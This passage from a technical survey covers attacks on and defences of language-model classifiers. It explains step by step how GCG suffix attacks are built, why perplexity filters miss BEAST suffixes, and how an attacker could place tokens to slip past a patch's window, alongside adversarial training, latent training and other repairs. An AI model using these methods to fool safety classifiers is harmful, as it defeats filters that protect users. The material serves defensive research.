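Ziegler's first remedy was to retrain far more often. The researchers had updated the model only once while they collected attacks with the tool, so a contractor could reuse a successful trick for a long time. With small batches and a new model after each one, the old tricks would soon stop working. Once the classifier blocked anything that looked like an attack, contractors would have to write injuries that looked like ordinary stories, and the telltale signs would no longer help it. (Later work with automatic attacks ran many such rounds.)

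He also wanted more blatant examples. Redwood had asked the contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The easiest way was to make the injury barely noticeable, so the training data filled with borderline cases. Paying contractors for the clearest injury that still got past the filter would have given the classifier better examples of the failures that mattered most.

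The third change was to the task. Ziegler proposed counting only injuries that the last sentence describes vividly, and training the generator itself to avoid them. Under the broad definition, a model could fail because it didn't understand a scene, so a larger model would do better without anyone learning much about how to prevent deliberate harm. Under the narrower one, a weak model would hardly ever fail, because writing a vivid injury takes some skill. In the AXRP interview, he added that the definition used in training should be wider than the one used in testing, to leave a margin of safety. Redwood had used the same broad definition for both, so the test included many borderline cases.

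These unforced mistakes are also why dmz didn't call the project a clear negative result. The project showed that a team that makes many poor choices won't easily achieve robustness, but a better-run attempt might have succeeded. Redwood's next step was to try adversarial training on simpler tasks that a program could check.

Years later, Redwood's leaders judged the project more harshly. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris says that the project went "kind of surprisingly badly" and that its techniques had little influence. He had asked Ethan Perez whether the paper had helped with constitutional classifiers, a later safety filter for chatbots, and learned that it hadn't made much difference. He now thinks the team should have started with a project that took a month.

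## Attack and defence compute in classifiers of different sizes

Ziegler suspected that Redwood's injury classifier was too small to learn much from its attack texts. A conversation with him led researchers at FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, to focus on how robustness changes with model size. In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked and retrained classifiers, the largest more than 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They extended the work in the paper's final version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. A program wrote all the attacks, so they could run dozens of rounds and measure how much compute (the number of arithmetic operations) attack and defence each used.

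### Six tasks and ten added tokens

Most of the classifiers came from Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so differences between them come mainly from size. The researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that picks a class, producing classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also used Qwen2.5, a stronger family from Alibaba. They attacked Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and retrained those with up to 7 billion. Each classifier learned one of six tasks, typically from 20,000 examples.

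| Task | Question for the classifier |
|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive or negative? |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations is the chatbot more helpful? |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations is the chatbot more harmless? |
| PasswordMatch | Did the user enter the system's password? |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer? |

Before any attack, every model had more than 85% accuracy on four of the tasks. The Helpful and Harmless tasks were much harder, and no model reached 75% on either.

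The attacker can only add ten tokens to the end of the text. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, this can't affect the correct answer. In one WordLength example, the model must decide whether "initial" or "smooch" is longer, and the prompt includes an instruction to ignore everything after the second word. "Initial" has seven letters and "smooch" has six, so the correct answer is "initial" whatever the attacker adds. The PasswordMatch prompt has a similar instruction.

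The other four tasks have no such guarantee, though a spam email with ten odd words at the end is still spam. Harmless is the least certain of the four. In one published example, the text added after the second conversation includes "They say you're too moronic", and a reader who took this for part of the conversation might well judge that conversation less harmless.

### From single flips to a suffix

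The main attack is GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, which other researchers had published in 2023 as an attack on chatbots. It uses HotFlip's estimate to choose whole tokens. The search starts with ten arbitrary tokens and repeats four steps:

1. It runs the classifier forward and backward once to get the gradient of the loss for the wrong label. This gives a value for every token in the vocabulary at each of the ten positions.
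2. At each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens that should lower this loss most, which makes 2,560 possible swaps.
3. It picks 128 of these swaps at random and runs the classifier on each.
4. It keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss.

Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the suffix has ten positions, so there are roughly 500,000 possible swaps at each step, of which GCG checks only 128. The random choice in step 3 does little harm because the gradient is better at finding a group of good tokens than at picking the best one. Unlike the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues, GCG here finds a new suffix for every text and chooses each swap from candidates across all positions. One of its suffixes, for a work email about a failed download, begins "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched".

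Howe and colleagues compared GCG with two attacks that don't use the classifier's gradients. RandomToken draws ten random tokens, checks the classifier's answer and tries again, up to 1,280 times. BEAST is faster than GCG but weaker. It uses beam search to build a 25-token suffix, taking candidates from a small language model.

BEAST's suffixes are also hard to filter out. An obvious defence against gibberish is to reject texts with high perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts them. The researchers calculated perplexity over a sliding window of ten tokens for 21 texts before and after a BEAST attack. The attack raised the highest value in only two texts and the average in nine. Perplexity already varied so much among ordinary texts that any cut-off would have blocked many of them or let many attacks through.

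### What size does on its own

Without adversarial training, the effect of classifier size on robustness depended on the task. On IMDB, a ten-step GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia classifier on almost 100% of the reviews and the largest on less than 20%. On WordLength, size made no difference. On Spam, the classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than the one with 123.7 million.

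Attack success on Spam still fell from about 90% to about 10% over the whole range of model sizes. In a talk on the project, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) calls this improvement "really quite inefficient" because it took a model about a thousand times larger.

The researchers used ten GCG steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch but only two on the other tasks, because longer attacks succeeded nearly every time whatever the model's size. The success rate below 20% on IMDB therefore means only that the largest model usually withstood a short attack.

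Chance also had a large effect on robustness. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early report on the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of the same Pythia model saved at different points in the last 3% of its original training. Although every copy was fine-tuned in the same way, some were much easier to attack than others. The choice of copy and the random seed could together matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. Their explanation is that training can end in many different sets of weights that do equally well on clean text, but only some of these also resist attacks, and ordinary training does not favour them.

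Word-level attacks have given similarly mixed results. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) used BAE to edit exam questions from MMLU and found that smaller models often did as well as larger ones from the same family. In several runs, the largest Llama 3.2 model tested, with 11 billion parameters, lost the most accuracy. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, the reward model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

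### What a longer attack buys

The pattern becomes much clearer when the attacker's effort varies too. Howe and colleagues express this effort as a share of the compute used in the model's original training, or pretraining. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes four. For a text of 250 tokens and a model with N parameters, one GCG step takes about 1,500N operations for the gradient and 64,000N for the 128 checks. Ten steps take 655,000N.

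Pretraining a Pythia model with N parameters took 6 × 300 billion × N operations. Ten attack steps take about one part in 2.7 million of that at every model size, because the compute for an attack is also proportional to N. In absolute terms, attacking a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute.

The researchers found that this share predicts the success rate ρ quite well. If κ is the attack compute, the results lie close to a straight line:

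$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. The slope a determines how fast the odds grow as the attacker uses more compute, and b sets the starting level. Suppose a short attack succeeds on 10% of texts, or odds of 1 to 9. With a slope of 1, ten times the compute multiplies the odds by ten and raises the success rate to 53%. With a slope of 0.5, the same increase multiplies the odds by only 3.2 and raises the rate to 26%.

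Under GCG on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, the larger Pythia models generally had a lower attack success rate at any given ratio of attack compute to pretraining compute. Their slopes were also generally flatter, so an attacker had to increase compute by a larger factor to achieve the same rise in success rate. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, size had little effect on the slope. Under BEAST on Spam, the slope was steeper for larger models in both families, so extra attack compute doesn't always have less effect on larger models.

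### The training loop

The defence resembles what Ziegler had wanted at Redwood, with small batches of attacks and a new model after each one. In every round, the program attacks part of the clean training data and adds 200 correctly labelled attacked texts to a growing pool. It then trains the model on 1,000 examples. Up to 800 come from the pool, and the rest from the 20,000 clean texts, so that the model can still do its original task. The attacks also get longer each round, because a model that has trained for a while easily withstands short ones.

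This table follows a model with a billion parameters, which trains for eight rounds.

| Round | Attacked texts in the pool | Attacked texts used | Clean texts used | GCG steps per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 15 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 22 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 | 36 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 800 | 200 | 64 |

Once the pool holds more than 800 texts, the program has to choose among them. It ranks them by recency and by how high the model's loss on them was, averages the two ranks, and favours texts near the top. A text 140 places below another is half as likely to be picked, and one 1,000 places below is about 1/150 as likely. Unlike A2T, which discarded its failed attacks, this loop keeps them, but it rarely uses old ones that the model already handles.

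After each round of training, Howe and colleagues searched again for attacks on the current model, using validation texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5%. On Spam, a 12-step attack had initially fooled all but one of the Pythia models more than half the time. After five rounds, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model and at most 1% of the time against the three largest. When they trained against GCG, all the models kept or improved their accuracy on clean text.

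Adversarial training took far less compute than using a bigger model. On IMDB, the task where size helped most, the model that resisted a short attack was more than 1,000 times larger. Adversarial training lowered GCG's success rate from 95% to 2% using less than 2% of the pretraining compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses a similar set of classification tasks and tries to reduce the compute further by perturbing the models' internal vectors.

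Larger models needed fewer rounds, but they also trained on stronger attacks sooner. To spend similar compute at each size, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest 5, and the attacks reached 64 steps only in each model's last round. By round 5, the largest model had trained on 64-step attacks, the billion-parameter model on 43-step attacks and the smallest on 13-step attacks. The larger models may have learned faster partly because of these harder examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also learned faster in the early experiments, where every attack used ten steps.

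*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports the same tendency for synonym attacks. After adversarial training, RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-large gained more robustness against TextFooler and A2T than BERT and the smaller GPT-2 did. In this case, the training lowered accuracy on unedited text.

Each round also takes more compute for a larger model, so fewer rounds don't necessarily use less compute in total. When Howe and colleagues compared models whose adversarial training used the same amount of compute relative to pretraining, the larger Pythia models started out more robust and stayed ahead, but all sizes improved at about the same rate. Needing fewer examples clearly helps when people have to write them, as at Redwood, where a larger classifier might have learned more from the same attacks.

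### Attacks the models hadn't trained on

The models had trained on GCG attacks of up to 64 steps, but they were also much harder to fool with 128 steps, at every size, and they resisted BEAST well. For HotFlip, it remained possible that training had only made the classifier's gradients misleading. The resistance to BEAST suggests that GCG training did more than that, because BEAST doesn't use those gradients. But BEAST is a weak attack, and resistance to a strong gradient-free search would be better evidence.

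Training on a weak attack gave little protection against a strong one. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on suffixes from RandomToken, the weak attack, then attacked them with GCG, the strong one. Across Spam and IMDB, GCG's success rate fell below 50% for only one model. Smaller models gained more from the training than larger ones. The researchers suspect that small models rely on crude cues, so training on many texts with strange endings is enough to help them, while larger models already handle such endings and need harder examples.

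In July 2024, Howe and colleagues had reported the opposite, that only the larger models benefited from RandomToken training. Those tests used models of up to about a billion parameters and a GCG attack of ten steps. The reversal is a reason to be cautious about any claim that larger models generalise better, at least until the claim has held up against several attacks.

The position of the added tokens also mattered. All the training attacks put them at the end of the text, so a model could have learned to ignore the last ten tokens, much as BiDAF seemed to ignore the last sentence of a passage. To test this, Howe and colleagues moved GCG's ten tokens to a point 90% of the way through the text. In one positive review of *Mr. Bean*, the attack inserted a string including "badly" and "1500" into the closing praise.

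Training on adversarial suffixes only partly protected the models against insertions elsewhere in the text. Larger Pythia models kept getting more robust to these insertions as they trained, but the smallest Spam model stopped improving and the smallest IMDB model got worse. Learning only to ignore the end of the text wouldn't help against the insertions, so the larger models must have learned something more general. The task mattered as well as model size, since models with about half a billion parameters handled the insertions on Spam but not on the much harder Harmless task.

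The training gave little protection when the attack put the tokens at the start of the text, so even the larger models had learned a defence that depended on position. Mixing positions during training would help, but only against the positions and attacks that the developer had thought of.

### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training, with one line for each model size. The vertical axis shows the attacker's compute per attacked text. Both axes show shares of pretraining compute on a logarithmic scale, so equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor.

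The slope of a line compares the two factors. If D is the defence compute and A the attack compute, the slope between two points is

$$s = \frac{\log_{10} A_2 - \log_{10} A_1}{\log_{10} D_2 - \log_{10} D_1}$$

Suppose a defender uses 0.1% (10⁻³) of pretraining compute, and the attacker then needs 10⁻⁷ of pretraining compute per text. If the defender uses ten times as much, 10⁻², the attacker needs five times as much, 5 × 10⁻⁷. On a log-log plot of attack compute against defence compute, the slope is log 5 / log 10, or 0.70. At that slope, doubling the defence compute multiplies the compute needed for an attack by only 1.6, whereas at a slope of 1 it would double it.

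A slope below 1 favours the attacker because the defender's compute has to grow faster than the attacker's. In the example, the defender first used as much compute as it takes to attack 10,000 texts, about 200 of which would fool the model at a success rate of 2%. After the tenfold increase, the defender's compute would be enough to attack 20,000 texts, about 400 of them successfully. The model is harder to fool, but each further gain takes more compute than the last, and an attacker who increases compute by the same percentage as the defender can fool it with more texts than before.

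On IMDB, the slopes for Pythia were below 1, and model size had little effect on them. On Spam, they were close to 1 for the smaller models and possibly lower for the larger ones. These early measurements used a target attack success rate of 5% rather than 2%. The researchers estimated the compute needed to reach an exact success rate by interpolating linearly between whole numbers of GCG steps, so small differences in slope mean little.

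The starting levels, which the slope doesn't capture, also favour the attacker. For Pythia on Spam, the defence axis runs from roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² of pretraining compute, while the attack axis runs from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. Gleave points out that defence therefore takes orders of magnitude more compute than attacking one text. The defender spends compute only once and the attacker spends it on every text, but this difference matters little to someone who needs to get only one email past a filter.

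### Why larger models might help the defender

Each line on the plot follows one Pythia model as its training continues. Larger models have higher lines, so a developer can also move to a higher line by building a bigger model. If two developers use the same share of pretraining compute for defence, an attacker needs a larger share to attack the larger model.

Suppose one model is ten times as large as another and both developers spend 0.1% of pretraining compute on defence. The larger model's defence then uses ten times as much compute. If an attack took the same share of pretraining compute for both models, it would also need ten times as much, and neither side would gain. But if the larger model's line is 1.5 times as high, the attack needs 15 times as much compute. The slope from the smaller model to the larger one is then log 15 / log 10, or about 1.18, even if the slope within each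 model is only 0.7.

This is how growth in model size could eventually favour defence. The argument assumes that the developer would build the larger model anyway, for its other abilities, so it excludes pretraining from the compute used for defence. However, Gleave argued in the 2024 talk that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, and that the overall balance doesn't change much with size.

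In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used the project's public Pythia data to measure the defender's side alone. The preregistered analysis estimated how much adversarial training compute a model with N parameters needs to bring attack success below 10%. This compute grew as N to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large would need about four times as much defence compute (between 2.6 and 6 times) but ten times as much pretraining compute. Defence therefore took up a smaller share of the total as models grew, although Canale notes that the training recipe also varied with size.

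All these measurements come from models of at most a few billion parameters, and extending the lines to much larger ones is a guess. If the lines of larger models don't keep rising, the argument for defence fails. The gap between sizes was also less distinct in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, though Qwen2.5 is a less controlled test because its smallest model was probably pretrained on more text than the others.

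Canale shows how a good fit on small models can still give the wrong forecast. Suppose the cost of defence has two parts, one for common weaknesses that grows slowly and one for rare weaknesses that grows fast:

$$B(n) = 100\,n^{0.5} + n^{1.2}$$

Here n is the model's size relative to the smallest one tested. Between n = 1 and n = 100, the first part makes up most of the total compute, which grows roughly as n to the power 0.55. A forecast from those two points for n = 1,000,000 would be more than 80 times too low, because the second part makes up almost all of the compute at that size. A forecast can also be too high if some weaknesses disappear in larger models.

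Image classifiers have been studied this way for longer, and the results give some reason for pessimism. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra compute improved adversarial training less than it improved ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier for small pictures of animals and vehicles that got 74% right under attack. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, and they estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time.

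People also classified only about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, because the attack had altered roughly one in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. Such pictures limit the accuracy a model can reach on a benchmark, however much compute it uses. On WordLength and PasswordMatch, every attacked text keeps its correct answer, so a similar plateau there would have to come from the model or its training.

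## Repairing a model's internal vectors

A 64-step GCG attack runs the classifier more than 8,000 times to produce one training example, mostly to check candidate tokens. Unlike tokens, the vectors inside a model can change in small steps, so a search over them can follow the gradient directly and needs only a few runs. Several repairs therefore work on the vectors rather than the text. But an attacker has to write text, so these repairs only help if protection against altered vectors carries over to altered words.

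### Noise on word embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained an LSTM on texts whose embeddings they had shifted in the most harmful direction. They joined the embeddings of a text into one long vector s and added

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s L$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss L, and dividing by its length keeps only its direction. The number ε sets how far the embeddings move. The model trains on both the original and the shifted embeddings, with the same label. The model could make the shift harmless by learning larger embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues rescaled all embeddings to a standard size.

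In the toy model from the first section, "perfect" has the embedding (1.2, 0.4), and the gradient there is (−0.20, 0.10). Moving only this embedding along the gradient by ε = 0.5 takes it to (0.75, 0.62) and raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.29. No word has that embedding, and the closest word is still "perfect", since "spotless" is far away at (−0.3, 0.9).

On IMDB, the method lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random noise lowered it only to 7.20%, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and hardly changes the loss. A variant that compares the model's outputs before and after the shift needs no labels, so it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and it reached an error rate of 5.91%.

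Adversarial training also improved the word embeddings. In the ordinary model, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" because the two words appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training, it was the 19th nearest. The distance matters because a model can't tolerate small shifts in the vector for "good" if such a shift turns it into "bad".

Miyato and colleagues proposed the method to improve accuracy and stated that it was not a defence. The shifted embedding matches no word, and an attacker normally can't access the embeddings.

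*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2019) extended the idea to BERT and RoBERTa. It builds each perturbation in several small steps instead of one large one. The backward pass for each step also yields the gradient for the model's weights with almost no extra computation, so FreeLB averages these gradients and updates the weights once at the end. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, BERT's overall score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. Even small gains were notable because adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images.

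Zhu and colleagues argued that their attack is stronger than any attack on text because it can make changes that no edit to the words could produce, but this is true only if the permitted shift is as large as the shift a word swap causes. In the toy model, "spotless" is 1.6 away from "perfect", so noise of size 0.5 cannot turn one into the other. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a check on real models that looked up the token closest to each perturbed embedding. The embeddings had moved substantially, but the closest tokens were still the original ones.

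Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only by shifting the embeddings further. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) later attacked a FreeLB-trained BERT with real word swaps. On SST-2's film-review sentences, its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 10.76%, compared with 6.32% for ordinary BERT. Embedding noise had given the HotFlip news classifier similarly modest protection.

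### Moving the attack deeper into the model

Each layer of a network computes a new vector for every token, called a hidden state. Latent adversarial training shifts these instead of the embeddings. If f stands for the layers before the shift and g for the layers after it, Casper and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

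To find the worst shift δ, the method takes a few steps along the gradient and shortens δ whenever its length exceeds ε. Training then adjusts the weights θ so that the model outputs the right answer y despite the shift.

Casper and colleagues reason that hidden states represent a text more abstractly than embeddings do. A small shift in a hidden state might make the rest of the network process an injury as a harmless event, even if nobody has found a sentence that has this effect. Many shifted states can't result from any real text. The researchers regard this as an advantage because it lets the training cover undiscovered failures, although it may also cover states that will never occur. To keep the states fairly realistic, they limit each number in a state to the range seen in the current batch.

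Latent adversarial training worked much better on images than on Redwood's injury texts, where it barely beat perturbing the embeddings. Against 18 kinds of image attack not used in training, it improved the balance of clean and robust accuracy by 68% more than perturbing the pixels did. In some settings, it even made a language model more responsive to a trigger phrase that the researchers had planted.

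### A low-rank patch

Latent adversarial training uses less compute than GCG, but it still updates every weight, and an eight-step search accounts for about two thirds of its compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce both the number of weights updated and the compute used by the search. It uses three tasks from Howe and colleagues' experiments (IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch) and the same ten-token suffix attacks.

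They first fine-tuned a classifier on clean data and froze all its weights. They then inserted a patch at one layer, which changes a hidden state h as follows:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

R picks out r directions in the space of hidden states, where r is the patch's rank, and Rh is the position of h along those directions. The patch replaces that position with Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Training adjusts only R, W and b.

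Suppose hidden states have three numbers and the patch has rank 1. On clean texts, the first number is usually 0.2 times the second. An attack changes (1, 5, 2) to (3, 5, 2). If R picks out the first number and W has learned to calculate it from the second, the patch replaces the 3 with 0.2 × 5 = 1 and restores the original state. A patch can undo an attack if the part of the hidden state that the attack left unchanged still contains enough information to calculate the original values of the rest.

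He and colleagues used rank 64. Hidden states in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model have 4,096 numbers, so R and W contain 262,144 numbers each. Together they make up 0.0066% of the model's size. The average across three models was 0.0118%.

Smaller patches were much less effective. With rank 4, GCG still fooled the Llama classifier on 94% of IMDB reviews. The rate was 87% with rank 16, 56% with rank 32 and 15% with rank 64, while clean accuracy stayed at 97% or 98%. He and colleagues report no results for higher ranks, so a larger patch might have done better.

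### Why correcting the last token isn't enough

Attention causes a problem for patching the last token's hidden state, which seems the natural place for the patch because these classifiers use it to compute their answer. At each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's hidden state, giving more weight to the tokens that seem relevant.

Suppose an attack shifts the hidden states of the last ten tokens by 2 in some direction, and the patch fully corrects only the last one. If attention gives the other nine tokens a combined weight of 0.3, the next layer reintroduces a shift of about 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in the last token. Later layers can add more. The altered tokens can also receive more attention than they should, which makes the reintroduced shift larger.

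In the experiments, patches in late layers worked much worse than patches in early or middle ones. A patch at the very end of the network would leave no later attention layer for the shift to leak through, but by then the attack's effects have spread through many layers, and a low-rank correction can't reliably remove them.

He and colleagues therefore apply the same patch to all of the last 20 tokens, at an early or middle layer. This window covers the whole ten-token suffix, so later layers draw on tokens the patch has already corrected. For Pythia on IMDB, widening the window from one token to 20 cut GCG's success rate from 61% to 26% and didn't affect accuracy on clean inputs.

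They also prove that if the patch restores every hidden state in the window to within a small distance of the original, there is a limit on how far an attack can move the last token's attention output in the next layer. They don't prove that a trained patch restores the states this closely, so the result explains the design but doesn't guarantee the model's answers.

### Attacking a pruned copy

He and colleagues also reduce the computation needed for the search by running it on a smaller version of the model. About two thirds of a transformer's weights are in blocks of units called neurons, and the smaller version omits a quarter of these neurons. The full model then trains on the harmful shift that the search finds.

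The choice of which neurons to remove matters a great deal. He and colleagues estimate how much the loss would change if a neuron's activation (its output) were zero. They multiply the activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, then add up the absolute values over a small set of clean texts. This is a linear estimate, like HotFlip's for a character flip. They remove the neurons with the lowest totals.

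For Pythia on IMDB, GCG attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the training attacks came from the full model and 33% when they came from the stand-in. When the stand-in was instead made by removing a random quarter of the neurons, the success rate was 95%, about as bad as with no defence. Removing half of the neurons, even by the better method, gave a rate of 89%. The shifts that harmed these last two stand-ins apparently did little harm to the full model, so training on them did little to protect it.

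### What the savings cost

He and colleagues compared the patch with latent adversarial training of all the weights, and with a version of the Howe group's method that trains on texts attacked by GCG. The first two columns of figures show clean accuracy and the others show GCG's success rate, all in per cent. The Qwen 2.5 model has 3 billion parameters and the Pythia model has 1.4 billion.

| Task and model | Clean, all weights | Clean, patch | GCG, no defence | GCG, all weights | GCG, patch | GCG, trained on attacked text |
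|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 98 | 97 | 2 | 15 | 58 |
| IMDB, Qwen 2.5 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 10 | 26 | 35 |
| IMDB, Pythia | 96 | 94 | 97 | 14 | 33 | 19 |
| Spam, Pythia | 100 | 99 | 96 | 29 | 8 | 11 |
| PasswordMatch, Pythia | 100 | 100 | 92 | 88 | 52 | 4 |

On IMDB, the patch and the stand-in together reduced the computation per training step by an average of 29.6% compared with latent training of all the weights. The reduction ranged from 16.3% for Llama to 41.0% for Qwen. However, GCG succeeded on an average of 25% of reviews, up from 9%. The reduction in memory may matter more to a developer with a single graphics card. Training the Qwen classifier took 14.8 gigabytes with the patch and 56.4 without it.

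On Spam, the patch did better than training all the weights. Pruning was part of the reason, since training the patch with attacks from the full model left GCG's success rate at 26%. He and colleagues suggest that pruning removed neurons irrelevant to the task. Each attack ran on only 100 texts, so differences of a few points mean little, but this one is too large to dismiss as chance in the choice of texts.

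On PasswordMatch, both forms of latent training left the classifier easy to fool, while training on real attacked text cut GCG's success rate to 4%. PasswordMatch prompts have only 12 to 20 tokens, so a ten-token suffix makes up at least a third of the attacked text. The hidden-state shifts used in latent training were evidently a poor substitute for such a large change. But training on attacked text needed far more computation. For Llama on IMDB, it took more than 20 times as much per step as latent training. It also did poorly there, though more rounds might have helped.

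Random suffixes succeeded against the patched Qwen IMDB classifier 38% of the time and GCG only 26%, although GCG can use the gradient. He and colleagues suspect that random suffixes exploit the classifier's tendency to call negative reviews positive, and that GCG didn't fully expose this tendency. Alternatively, the patch may have made the gradient less reliable for finding attacks without removing all of the weakness.

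### An attacker who knows about the window

The person making the repair has to guess roughly where an attacker's tokens will be, but doesn't need to know which tokens they are. Using Pythia on IMDB, He and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess. When GCG's tokens came 90% of the way through the review, the patch lowered the attack's success rate from 58% to 34%. When they came at the start, the patch lowered it from 26% to 24%.

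In all these tests, GCG had access to the gradients of the complete model, including the patch, but it never searched for ways around the patch. An attacker who knew about the window could follow the ten harmful tokens with 20 innocent words, so that the patch corrected only those words. He and colleagues leave longer searches and attacks that exploit the location of the window or the layer to future work. Their GCG attacks ran for only ten steps, while Howe and colleagues tested their retrained classifiers with up to 128.

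### Removing the dominant direction

PuRe, a repair by Wang and colleagues, removes a direction that the token vectors in BERT's last layer tend to share. Frequent words such as "the" line up with this direction especially closely. Wang and colleagues suspect that attackers can exploit such a predictable direction. The repair uses no attacks in training and makes no assumption about where an attack comes from.

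For each text, they stack the token vectors as the rows of a table X, find the direction v₁ along which the rows are largest overall (the first principal component), and subtract it:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)\,v_1^{\top}$$

If the token vectors are (4, 1), (4, −1) and (3, 0), the dominant direction is the first coordinate. Subtracting each vector's component in that direction leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), so only the differences in the second coordinate remain. A step without trainable weights then combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, and the developer fine-tunes the whole model as usual.

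The table gives the percentage of texts that BERT classified correctly, with and without a TextFooler attack. The datasets cover film reviews (SST-2 and MR), customer reviews (CR), subjective and objective sentences (SUBJ), paraphrases (MRPC) and entailment (SICK).

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PuRe | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, FreeLB | Attacked, PuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.09 | 90.88 | 6.32 | 10.76 | 30.37 |
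| MR | 85.64 | 85.64 | 5.35 | 7.32 | 25.89 |
| CR | 92.28 | 88.82 | 3.99 | 11.70 | 37.23 |
| SUBJ | 97.40 | 96.75 | 25.30 | 44.40 | 67.85 |
| MRPC | 84.40 | 82.20 | 2.32 | 11.48 | 17.22 |
| SICK | 86.93 | 84.32 | 20.81 | 28.05 | 38.67 |

PuRe gave more protection than FreeLB on all six datasets and added only about 20% to training time, whereas FreeLB took 2.6 times as long as ordinary training. PuRe lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.5 points, probably because the dominant direction also contains some useful information.

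Despite the method's name, its way of combining tokens helped more than removing the direction did in Wang and colleagues' tests on SST-2. Removal alone raised accuracy under TextFooler to only 10.27%, while the way of combining tokens alone raised it to 16.09%. The two together raised it to 30.37%.

Randomness also contributed to PuRe's robustness. To save time, PuRe approximates the dominant direction using random numbers. When Wang and colleagues calculated it exactly, accuracy under attack fell from 30.37% to 24.49% on SST-2 and from 17.22% to 3.86% on MRPC, hardly better than ordinary BERT. They speculate that unpredictable results make the attacker's search harder. TextFooler compares the classifier's scores before and after each swap, so random variation could lead it to pick the wrong words. An attacker who knew this could run each candidate several times and average the scores. Wang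 and colleagues report no such attack, so the MRPC result in particular may overstate how much of the weakness PuRe removed.

The benefit was small on Qwen 2.5, a newer type of model. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.66% to 9.06% but didn't improve under two other attacks. Removing the top three directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.18%. Removing five raised it only slightly more, to 13.73%, and cut clean accuracy from 93.47% to 87.64%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

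### Corrections written as sentences

A developer who already knows what a model gets wrong can correct it more precisely. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer write the correction in English, for example "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". The system should apply this correction to a sentence that calls some tacos "the bomb", but not to one about a real bomb found in a restaurant.

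They added two parts to T5, a language model from Google. The gate estimates the probability g that the condition c holds for a text x. The interpreter, I, predicts a new answer from the text and the consequence q ("food is good"). The final answer mixes this with the original model's answer f:

$$\mathrm{Fix}(x) = g(x,c)\cdot I(x,q) + [1-g(x,c)]\cdot f(x)$$

Suppose the original model gives both sentences a 0.2 probability of being positive, and the interpreter gives both 0.95. If the gate's value is 0.9 for the sentence about tacos, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. If the gate's value is 0.02 for the sentence about a real bomb, the combined probability is 0.215, close to the original 0.2.

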